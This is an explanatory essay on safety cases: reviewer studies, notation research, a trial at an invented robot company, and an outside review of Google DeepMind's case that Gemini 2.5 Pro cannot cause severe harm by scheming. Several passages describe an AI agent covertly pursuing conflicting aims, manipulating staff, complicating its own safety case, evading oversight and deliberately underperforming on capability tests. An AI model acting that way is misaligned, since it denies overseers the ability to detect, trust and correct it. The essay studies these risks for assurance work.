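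Researchers mostly suggest graphical notations, although Holloway expected the safety community to settle on text, with diagrams in a supporting role. Of the 51 studies of security cases covered in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), 27 suggest GSN, nine suggest CAE and six suggest text. Industry still typically uses free text, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), so most readers don't get the notation that researchers study most.

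### What experiments have shown

Holloway thought a fair experiment on notations would be very difficult, and that nobody seemed to have done one. The experimenter would have to choose an audience, allow for some people preferring pictures and others words, and decide whether it is worse for a notation to leave readers unconvinced by a good argument or to convince them of a bad one. Twelve years later, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) still found very little research on whether safety case methods work at all, and attributed this partly to a shortage of public cases and of funding.

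The nearest experiments used other kinds of document. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave two groups tasks about possible attacks on a computer system. Both groups used diagrams that differed only in their annotations, which showed the risk information as graphical symbols for one group and as text for the other. Both groups understood the information equally well, but the group with symbols spent 23% less time on each task. Because both groups used diagrams, the study provides little evidence about how diagrams compare with prose.

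A pilot by de la Vara, Marin and colleagues (2016) compared how well people understand safety standards from text and from diagrams. Later results were mixed. None of these experiments asked people to find the weakest point of a safety argument or predict when it would fail. They give an assessor no good reason to reject a case because it is written in prose, or to assume that a diagram makes a case comprehensible.

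Habli and colleagues raise another possibility, that safety cases work by prompting engineers to understand their own system better. If so, much of the benefit comes from writing the case, and an official who receives the finished document may miss it. The engineers may miss it too if software writes the case for them.

### Elgin's account of understanding

Bloomfield also worries that assurance documents, which tools can now generate quickly, may look coherent although nobody has understood the system. He borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programming with AI, where it describes people accumulating working code faster than they learn how it works.

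Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin to explain what is missing. In her account, people understand a topic when they can use a connected body of information, grounded in fact, to reason, explain and act. He matches her main ideas to parts of Assurance 2.0. The pump examples below are invented.

| Elgin's idea | Where it appears in Assurance 2.0 | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments: what someone accepts as a basis for reasoning | Claims, assumptions and theories | The motor circuit works independently of the software |
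| Felicitous falsehoods: simplifications that are untrue but reveal what matters | Models, justified by side-claims | The drug flows at a steady rate, although the motor really delivers it in small pulses |
| Tethering: the account's connection to the world | Evidence, and the weighing of it | The fault tests |
| Coherence: the parts fit together and support one another | Standard argument steps and consistency checks | The trial used the same dose limits as the pump on sale |
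| Reflective equilibrium: a balance that people reach by revising the parts, and may have to revise again | The search for defeaters | The developer adds the concentration hazard and reworks the argument |

The felicitous falsehood is the most useful addition, because safety engineers usually treat simplifications as defects to apologise for. Assuming steady flow lets a reader calculate the dose by multiplying rate by time, but the assumption is not good enough for a drug so strong that a single pulse matters. A reader who knows both the calculation and this limit can use the simplification and predict when the argument will fail.

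Bloomfield warns that coherence can mislead, since conspiracy theories are often coherent. He also cites the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that people first try to force unprecedented events into old categories. He admits that Assurance 2.0 has no mechanism for showing that a reader has grasped the case, and proposes two documents to fill this gap. An Understanding Basis would argue that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker would state what they do and don't understand.

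### The trial at an invented company

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops these documents into a method and reports a trial of it. Over 12 weeks, four people with backgrounds including safety engineering and philosophy played the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to speed up programming with an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The trial focused on scheming, where the agent covertly pursues aims that conflict with the company's.

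The method has five stages:

- **Stage A, scope:** the organisation names the decision, the person accountable for it and the consequences of a mistake. It also needs an existing safety case. RobotCorp began with a plan to deploy the agent for general use and with a published DeepMind case about scheming.
- **Stage B, Understanding Basis:** experts put the case into Assurance 2.0 form, check its logic, look for doubts and simplifications, and compare it with outside sources.
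- **Stage C, Personal Understanding Statement:** the decision-maker shows what they have grasped and records what they haven't.
- **Stage D, revision:** gaps found in stage C send people back to change the case, the system or the decision.
- **Stage E, verdict:** the understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

In Stage B, the team examined four candidates for felicitous falsehoods, such as the assumption that an AI's ability to act unnoticed is like a person's. None qualified. Three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth. The team also compared the case with official British guidance on employees who turn against their employer. As with the pump's hazard list and the FDA's tables, checking against an outside source revealed risks the case had left out. For example, the agent might manipulate staff or help an outsider get into RobotCorp's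 systems.

In stage C, the decision-maker has to understand four things: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the company faces this decision and not another. (RobotCorp could instead have trained its programmers or outsourced the work.) For each, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities. These are some of the tests about the system:

| Ability | Test | Pass |
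|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then answer questions for 15 minutes | The colleague can correctly restate the hazards and controls |
| Reason | With the case closed, work out how the agent could cause harm | The answer matches the case, and the decision-maker can defend anything extra as a new doubt |
| Predict | Say what would happen after changes chosen in secret, such as halving the human reviewers' capacity | At least five of six predictions are right or well reasoned |
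| Challenge | Find errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are | The decision-maker finds and explains all of them |
| Revise | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation | Each condition is concrete, measurable and important |

The decision-maker also records what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. One team member recorded a limited understanding of how Gemini works internally, which didn't matter because the decision depended only on its behaviour. Another had no understanding of where the top claim's figure came from (a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months), and the decision did depend on that. The team had noted in its own list of doubts that nobody had derived the figure, so the problem was a gap in the case, not in the reader's understanding.

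Nobody can grasp every part of a large case, so the decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding if they can justify doing so. This gets difficult in practice, because a company's chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how such a chain could be justified.

In practice, the team made revisions throughout. They limited the agent to product developers, added controls, and changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work. Barrett and colleagues count this as their main finding, because the search for understanding changed the engineering. This seems a real benefit, but narrowing the question can also hide a problem. The team left harm from human malice and from the agent's honest mistakes to separate cases outside the project.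 One of the method's warning signs is a case that becomes coherent only by narrowing its boundary, yet the team recorded no such problem.

In the trial, the team wrote tests of understanding, but nobody took them. The trial shows that people can write such tests, but not whether the tests separate readers who understand the case from readers who don't. The decision-makers would mark some of the answers themselves. Writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped to build the case. An official who arrived at the end would probably have more gaps.

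### Rigour against readability

*The role of formalism in system requirements* (2019) points out that text and diagrams can each be formal or informal. An author can therefore make an argument more rigorous without using diagrams.

Some kinds of rigour, such as defining terms, help every reader. DeepMind's case didn't define "severe harm", so the RobotCorp team defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. A factory worker can understand this definition as well as an engineer can, and can object to it. The team also criticised the undefined term "basic situational awareness", because it would let someone design or interpret tests to get the answer they wanted.

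Making safety cases more formal may make them harder for readers to understand and challenge. Bloomfield worked on a tool that assembles safety cases automatically from reusable formal theories. He hopes reviewers will then only need to understand the theories and check that they apply. But he also acknowledges that checking a theory might be as hard as reviewing the whole case, that reviewers might learn less from a finished case than from arguing over one, and that the generated case might not reflect how people operate the system. He concludes that a tool that weakens reviewers' ability to challenge an argument "might be a net loss", even if the argument is formally correct. He has not yet tested these hopes or doubts.

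The people who can spot a false premise, such as the claim that the pump has no other hazards, may never have read a formal argument. False premises will therefore tend to go unnoticed in a case that only logicians can read. Writing the case only for ward managers may instead leave invalid steps unnoticed.

One compromise is to write both a formal version and a plain one, but the two can become inconsistent. Barrett and colleagues list a check that the narrative matches the technical argument, but had not completed it. To test the plain version, they propose that the decision-maker write one page about the system and its risks for a production-line worker. A non-specialist must then be able to answer basic questions correctly, and an expert must find no misleading simplifications.

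A plain explanation can also do harm if its author wants approval. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI agent that influences the case for its own safety, for instance by making the case too complicated for the decision-maker to follow. One of RobotCorp's controls hides the agent's explanation of its code from human reviewers until they have looked at the code themselves. The planned evidence for this control is a trial, not yet run, that compares how many faults are caught by reviewers who see the explanation and by reviewers who don't.

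## Do reviewers find the flaws in a case?

Every method so far ends with a person judging an argument, but trials of safety case reviewers like the one planned for RobotCorp's code reviewers are hard to find. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) imagined slightly changing a sound safety case so that it becomes unsound, and asked how confident anyone can be that a human reviewer would notice.

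In the infusion pump case, someone could delete the side-claim that there are no other hazards, or change the bench test report so that the bag hung halfway up the stand instead of at the top. Either version would read as smoothly as the original. Real cases are also far longer, and an experienced practitioner told Rushby that regulators without a strong safety culture would pass almost anything after asking some searching questions about small points.

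### Two readers and three real cases

Rushby's worry had some evidence behind it. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in published safety cases for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight cases and chose three that an outsider could follow. These covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and air traffic control across European airspace. Two members of the team read each argument separately, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, and then met to agree on which objections were right. The overlap between the two readers is the sum of their counts minus the combined total.

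| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The two readers found 45 flaws, but only eight were noticed by both. Part of the difference arose because the vertical separation case repeated one bad inference 15 times, and Reader A stopped marking it after the first few while Reader B marked every instance. But counting that inference once doesn't improve the agreement, because it leaves 31 different flaws, of which both readers found five.

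Of the 31 flaws, Reader A found 24 and Reader B found 12. B found five of A's 24, or about a fifth. If B found a fifth of all the flaws, the total was about 58, and both readers missed some 27. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small and the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the true total is probably higher. If the two readers were looking for different things, it is lower.

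Some of the flaws were obvious once someone had pointed them out. The vertical separation case included a claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four premises supporting it was about validity, and the other three were that various parts of the training had a specification. Both readers noticed that the argument in the airspace case went region by region, without covering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

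Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement and had no independent list of flaws, so the study gives no error rate in the usual sense. The two readers themselves decided what counted as a flaw, and they dropped one of Reader A's objections to the waste case after deciding that the reasoning was sound. They expected to find fallacies, and two of the cases were preliminary. They judged the form of the arguments, without expert knowledge of air traffic or geology. Such readers would have had little chance of discovering that a Nimrod had no fire suppression where its safety case claimed it did.

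### What practitioners rely on

Professional reviewers know more about the systems, but their practices vary a good deal. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, 16 of them as reviewers. They had an average of 16 years in the field.

All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had also used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and two had tried a numerical method on a real system. Only five described checking each step of the argument to see whether the premises supported the conclusion. They usually contrasted this with reviews of spelling, grammar or notation. Five may be an undercount, since the interviewer asked open questions and didn't read out a list of methods. Still, one participant thought that the industry trusts peer review more than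 it should.

*LLMs as Judges* cites Tim Kelly's explanation of why reviews become superficial. Reviewers often have to dig the argument out of a mass of documents, which Kelly called "industrial archaeology", and may end up commenting on the presentation because that is what they can see.

One interviewee's company had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first tried listing doubts about the argument, it found about 25 problems that nobody had seen before, and about 12 of them had no easy fix. If this one person's recollection is accurate, listing doubts can reveal flaws that a company has missed while writing one safety case after another.

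Seventeen of the 19 practitioners said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. All 19 came from the researchers' professional networks, and people who do this work for a living might be expected to find it useful. Nine worried that different assessors would reach different results, but the researchers did not test this by giving two practitioners the same case and comparing their verdicts.

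Diemert and colleagues measured agreement between their own two analysts, who labelled the interview transcripts separately. On the detailed labels, the analysts agreed 57% of the time at first and 97% after discussion. Two assessors of a safety case might well settle their differences the same way, and a regulator who saw only their joint report would not know how much they had disagreed at first.

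### The Large Hadron Collider

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues had access to people who knew the system, unlike Greenwell's readers. They built an assurance case for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. A single proton beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If something goes wrong, the protection system is supposed to steer the beam out of the ring and into a block of graphite within 400 microseconds.

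Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that specialises in assurance cases, wrote the case with a doctoral student, using only public documents. Writing it took 92 working days. The finished case had 506 nodes, 105 of which were doubts about whether the system would work. Five other engineers spent two weeks reviewing it. Three senior CERN experts then checked the list of doubts and edited the argument.

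The builders had classed 102 of their doubts as relevant, and the experts agreed with every one, so precision (the share of reported items that are correct) was 1.0. The experts also identified six relevant doubts that the builders had missed or misjudged, so recall (the share of all relevant doubts that the builders had recognised) was 102 out of 108, or 0.94. The five internal reviewers had missed four of the six. Three of these were statements that the builders had presented as claims and the experts turned into doubts. The fourth was a new doubt, that the monitors might process the beam's energy incorrectly. The builders had listed the other two but dismissed them as irrelevant.

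The recall of 0.94 may be too high, because the experts started from the builders' own list of 105 doubts. They probably added fewer than they would have thought of with a blank page, and the total of 108 excludes any doubt that neither group thought of. The test would have been harder if the experts had written down their own doubts before seeing the case.

The builders of the case started with 15 doubts about risks that the public documents didn't cover in detail. The experts could point to safeguards against five of these risks, and CERN confirmed that the other ten doubts were relevant. A gap in the public documents is not necessarily a gap in the machine or in what CERN's engineers know. When the builders used the case to suggest performance measures for the protection system, CERN replied that it was already tracking them.

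Viger and colleagues call the effort negligible compared with the ten years and roughly $4.4 billion it took to build the collider, but that doesn't show the case was worthwhile. Ninety-two days of extra fault analysis would have been just as negligible, and nobody knows what it would have found.

### Handing the review to software

Rushby responded to his own thought experiment by proposing that a program check the logic and leave everything else to expert reviewers. He translated a small argument by Holloway, about a control system with three hazards, into formal logic. A theorem prover (a program that checks proofs) confirmed the logic in seconds and listed the documents that people still had to vouch for, including the hazard analysis.

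Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 20 papers that proposed using programs to check formal arguments and found that none gave substantial evidence for the benefits it claimed. According to Graydon, such a program can catch a conclusion that also appears among the premises, or two premises that contradict each other, but not a word used in two senses. Given that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, it will conclude that the Desert Bank, which lends money, is next to a river. He points out that a program could not detect the flaws Greenwell and colleagues found from the form of an argument alone.

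He also doubts that the work divides as neatly as Rushby hoped. An engineer might correctly measure how long a program takes to run without interruption. A reviewer who checked only the measurement would approve it, and the logic would pass the automated check. Someone has to look at both to notice that other tasks will constantly interrupt the program in use.

Programs that process the words might do better. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) were already trying to automate the search for fallacies because manual review needs expensive expertise. Researchers then turned to large language models. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which the model answered 22 questions about the notation of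 eliminative argumentation, such as what kinds of defeater there are. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model could explain what a defeater was and make one up, but nobody had yet tested whether it could find one in a real case.

Several groups then tried that, also with GPT models. *LLMs as Judges* lists the measures they used, such as how informative, useful and coherent the proposed doubts were. None of them measures the share of real flaws that a model finds. A 2025 critical review by Graydon and Lehman concluded that more research is needed to tell whether language models can do assurance work at all.

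*LLMs as Judges* (November 2025) tested models on reviewing whole arguments rather than proposing doubts. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four cases drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. They varied the instructions and the review criterion and repeated everything five times, which produced 960 reviews. They couldn't calculate error rates because they had no reference set of cases with known flaws. Instead, one researcher agreed on guidelines with a colleague and then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5.

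The models did best at checking whether the diagram followed the rules of the notation. With the most detailed instructions, their average usefulness scores for this ranged from 1.9 to 3.5, where lower is better. For criticising the argument, which is what an assessor most needs, every model averaged between 3.0 and 3.55.

One of the four cases was for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. DeepSeek-R1 correctly noted that the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no support. Gemini noted this too, but wrongly added that underinfusion had no support either, apparently because the diagram labelled both goals G3. Duplicate labels like this were among the few flaws the researchers knew about in advance. The models reliably found at least half of them but not all, although a short script could have found every one.

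The models also graded the cases themselves. Their average grades were fairly close, but on individual cases they agreed about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

All four models came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and far more capable ones have followed, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Even with better models, the reference is still missing. A manufacturer who gets a much more perceptive review of its pump case still needs to know how often the reviewer misses a hazard and how often it invents one.

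### The sceptics

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alan Wassyng, a software researcher at McMaster University, have both questioned whether safety cases make systems safer. Leveson's main objection is that engineers who argue that their own design is safe are prone to confirmation bias, and that they should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

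A sceptic could use the evidence so far to argue that safety cases may be unhelpful or even harmful. Regulators adopted them without a trial. The fall in offshore accidents had several possible causes, and airliner software has an excellent record without explicit arguments. The developer chooses the evidence, writes the case and wants approval, while the reviewer receives a long document that argues for one conclusion. In the only study here that compared two readers of the same safety cases, the readers mostly noticed different flaws. The omissions most likely to kill someone, such as a missing hazard, don't show in the document. A document that looks rigorous may then do harm, as the Nimrod's did, by convincing people that somebody has already checked. The engineers who work on it could also have spent that time looking for hazards.

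Graydon wants people who claim a benefit for formal arguments to show that the errors such arguments would prevent are common enough to matter, and that the gain is worth losing the readers who can't follow symbols. The same standard should apply to safety cases in general. The claim that safety cases improve safety is too vague for any result to contradict it. A testable claim would be that reviewers who get a structured argument find more hazards, in the same number of hours, than reviewers who get only the evidence.

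Defenders of safety cases can reply that standards have not passed this test either. Rushby sees a standard as a generic safety case that a whole community has worked out and then published without its argument. If reviewers are bad at judging arguments, leaving the argument out won't help them. Governments also turned to safety cases because of disasters under the older, standards-based approach, and Rushby thought that recent aircraft accident reports left no room for complacency about software standards. Neither approach therefore has the advantage in trials, but standards still have the airliners' safety record in their favor, and the benefit of a whole industry arguing over one text.

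A better answer to Leveson's objection is that a safety case can include the attempt to show that the system is unsafe. In the collider case, a fifth of the nodes are doubts. But this answer largely concedes her point that the value lies in that attempt. The interviewee's company had been writing safety cases release after release, but people found the 25 problems only when they started trying to defeat the argument.

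A lack of evidence for safety cases is also not evidence against them. Serious accidents are so rare that a regulator could wait decades for enough of them to compare two regimes, which excuses the lack of data on accidents. But the lack of data on reviewers has no such excuse, because reviewers could produce some in a few days.

### An experiment on reviewers

The experiment would turn Rushby's thought experiment into a real one. It needs several full-sized cases from companies willing to release them, and the collider case is already public. Experts on each system would first agree on a version that they accept. The experimenters would then make altered copies, each with several planted flaws, and leave some copies alone so that they could count false alarms. For the pump, the flaws might be these:

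| Planted flaw | Change to the pump case | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Delete the side-claim that there are no other hazards | Logic |
| Irrelevant evidence | Support the claim about the valve with the tests of the motor circuit | Careful reading |
| Weakened evidence | Hang the bag halfway up the stand in the bench tests | Knowing what the test was for |
| False premise | Claim that the motor circuit has its own power supply when the design shows a shared one | Checking the case against the design |
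| Missing hazard | Remove the wrong concentration and everything that deals with it | Knowing how wards work |

The experimenters would randomly assign professional assessors to four groups and give each assessor the same number of hours. One group would get the evidence and a description of the system but no argument. Another would get the full case and be told only to decide whether it is compelling, comprehensible and valid. A third would be required to record, for every step, whether the conclusion follows. The last would be required to list doubts and investigate them. The experimenters would count the flaws of each type found, the false alarms, and how often two people in the same group reached the same verdict on the same copy.

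The experiment would be a manageable size. Suppose open review finds 40% of the flaws and a better method finds 60%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 94 independent attempts to find a flaw in each group. If each assessor looks for ten flaws, the attempts are not independent, because a good assessor will find most of them. A correlation of 0.2 between one person's attempts multiplies the requirement by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 263 attempts, or 27 assessors per group. Four groups would need 108 people, and at two days each they would work 216 days, a little over twice what the collider case took. Recruiting the people would be harder than paying for their time, since the interview study reached only 19.

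If the group without an argument found as many flaws as the others, the sceptics would be right that the argument doesn't help reviewers. If almost everyone failed to notice the missing hazards, regulators would do better to have reviewers compare hazard lists with outside sources. And if people in the open-review group disagreed about whether to accept the same copy, that would be direct evidence that the wording in Def Stan 00-56 doesn't settle whether a case is acceptable, as it is meant to.

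Language models could review the same copies with little extra effort, and this would let the experimenters measure the models' error rates properly. The experimenters would have to use unpublished cases, because a model that had seen the original in its training data might spot the changes from memory.

Testing whether writing a safety case makes a system safer needs a separate trial with developers. Each team would receive the same design, containing hazards known to the experimenters. Half the teams would write a safety case, and the other half would spend the same hours on hazard analysis without writing one. The experimenters would then count how many of the hazards each team found and fixed.

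Both experiments are limited because people can plant only the flaws they can imagine. The best material would therefore include some old cases whose real flaws were found years later, given to reviewers who don't know what happened.

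## A test of the methods: an outside review of an AI safety case

In April 2026, six reviewers tried most of the methods described so far on one real safety case, Google DeepMind's argument that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Nobody had planted flaws in the case, so we can't estimate an error rate from the review, but it does show which methods turned up problems.

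### How AI developers came to write safety cases

In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and offered safety cases as one way to do so. Google DeepMind published its scheming case in May 2025. That October, Anthropic argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that its Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, and described the report as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

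AI rules give an assessor little help in judging these documents. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires them to justify accepting a model's systemic risks and to state when that justification would no longer hold, but they set their own criteria for what is acceptable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

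Company frameworks leave the same gap. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The company releases a model externally only after judging its results against these thresholds acceptable. It describes its approach to misalignment, including scheming, as exploratory.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company thought it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations, and it was still writing the framework that would turn them into rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, introduced safety cases alongside reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and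 before release. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), the process demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and OpenAI accepts that this will slow releases. This description doesn't tell an assessor how strong the evidence must be.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to a criterion. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability limit. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

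### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the scheming case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to pursue a goal without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowing relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings, and being able to use them. The argument runs as follows:

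1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. So the model can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The main step is deductive, since the conclusion follows from the premises. The argument also doesn't require proof that the model's aims are good, which would be harder to provide. DeepMind supported the first premise with published papers and a comparison with human employees, and the second with the model's poor results in five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

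The "at least one" in the second premise looks like Bishop and Bloomfield's remedy of two independent chains of reasoning, but the two chains here are not independent. If they were, someone who was 80% sure that the model lacked stealth and 80% sure that it lacked situational awareness could be 96% sure that it lacked at least one. But the model might have done badly in both sets of tests for the same reason. The testers might have failed to bring out its full abilities, or it might have underperformed on purpose.

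### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0 and drew their arguments in the CAE notation.

The reviewers had little contact with the developer. Phuong clarified what the top claim meant before the project started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review doesn't record what, if anything, DeepMind said about it.

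| Step | What the reviewers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | Read the case separately and wrote down their doubts | Early versions of many later findings |
| Scope | Compared the top claim with guidance from other industries | No definition of the harm, the system or its setting |
| Logic | Went through every element of the argument | Missing side-claims, and evidence with no explanation of why it supports its claim |
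| Search for doubts | Listed doubts against each claim | 20 doubts |
| Key premises | Read the cited sources and looked for counterexamples | A premise that rests on an analogy |
| Risk analysis | Worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm | Routes to harm that need neither ability |
| Weighing evidence | Asked how strongly the tests support each claim | A useful exercise, but not a useful output |
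| Counter-cases | Wrote three arguments that the case fails | The main objections in a form that DeepMind could answer |
| Confidence | Nothing, because the case had not passed the earlier checks | None |

### What the claim left undefined

DeepMind claims in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without defining severe harm. In a separate paper, DeepMind described such harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers thought that, until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to state which harms its case covers. To continue their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based this partly on New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and partly on a British government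 scale for security risks.

The case was just as vague about where the model would be used. DeepMind wrote that it applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run services that billions of people use. It was also unclear whether the "model" included the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. The reviewers mapped the whole system themselves, identifying eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind had mainly tested just one, the language model itself.

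The top claim in the diagram was also broader than the argument beneath it. It covers any harm from a misaligned model, but the text mostly discusses harm from scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The abstract is also more cautious, calling the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the diagram says they "could not" cause it.

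The case's expiry date was also vague. DeepMind expected the case to hold for a model's immediate successors within four months, but didn't tie that to anything measurable. The case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness is useful in a product, so the developer would spend those months trying to improve it.

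An assessor can find most of these faults without special tools, because any safety case has to specify the system's use and environment, and DeepMind's leaves both unclear.

### Twenty doubts, half of them already known

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for doubts about every element, and then criticised each other's work. DeepMind had already noted 10 of their final 20 doubts. For example, it had acknowledged that its comparisons with human performance relied on very few people, and that companies might supervise AI less closely than they supervise staff to save money.

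Under Assurance 2.0, a developer that admits a doubt about its safety case must still show that the resulting risk is negligible. DeepMind wrote that its case should hold in the near future despite the doubts, so the reviewers assumed that it had accepted the risks. They found no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. The case was therefore unfinished by this standard, though DeepMind had been more open about its weaknesses than most developers are.

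The reviewers' objection to the "at least one" in the second premise seems partly misplaced. They wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, because a model with only one might still cause harm. That is a doubt about the first premise, which says that harm requires both. The first premise matters most, because what DeepMind must show depends on whether it is true. If it is true, showing that the model lacks one ability is enough. If either ability can be enough for harm, DeepMind must show that the model lacks both. If severe harm can happen without either, for instance because an employee mistakenly gives the model far too much access, no result on these tests would establish the top claim. The reviewers' own risk analysis included such cases.

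### The premise that rested on an analogy

DeepMind supported the first premise partly with the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary supervision stops everyone except the most skilled saboteurs, a model under similar supervision would need a top human's stealth to cause severe harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with the assertion that supervision of employees has historically been enough, which they called "an intuitive analogy".

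The analogy depends on three further premises that the case does not establish. Ordinary supervision must have prevented severe harm by insiders in the past, companies must supervise AI at least as closely as they supervise people, and AI must resemble people in the ways that matter for supervision. DeepMind itself lists doubts about the second and third, and the reviewers used examples to argue against the first.

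On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. In both cases, the harmful change went through a privileged channel, the ordinary checks failed, and nobody needed exceptional skill at acting covertly.

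The examples are good but less decisive than they first look. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers required for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts. Both were also accidents. CrowdStrike still refutes DeepMind's sentence as written, which covers every way a person might cause harm, but a defender could fall back on the narrower claim that supervision stops people who *intend* severe harm. An accident doesn't directly refute that claim, although checks that miss a fault nobody is hiding give little reason to expect that they would catch sabotage.

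In an appendix, the reviewers mention a third case that fits the narrower claim better. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders hid his positions. DeepMind could answer that he was unusually good at hiding them, as its premise requires. To settle this, someone would have to review many cases of insider harm and judge how much skill each one took, which is roughly the evidence promised in the diagram.

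DeepMind cited "expert consensus" for the other half of the premise, that harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read the two works it cited and found support for the idea that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but not for "basic" as the threshold. One of the works also discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness. Like the search for examples, this check took only reading and some knowledge of the field.

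### What weighing the evidence added

Two reviewers then applied confirmation theory, the approach behind Good's measure, and recorded their judgements in words.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of a top human | Weak |
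| The model fails the tests of situational awareness | Moderate |
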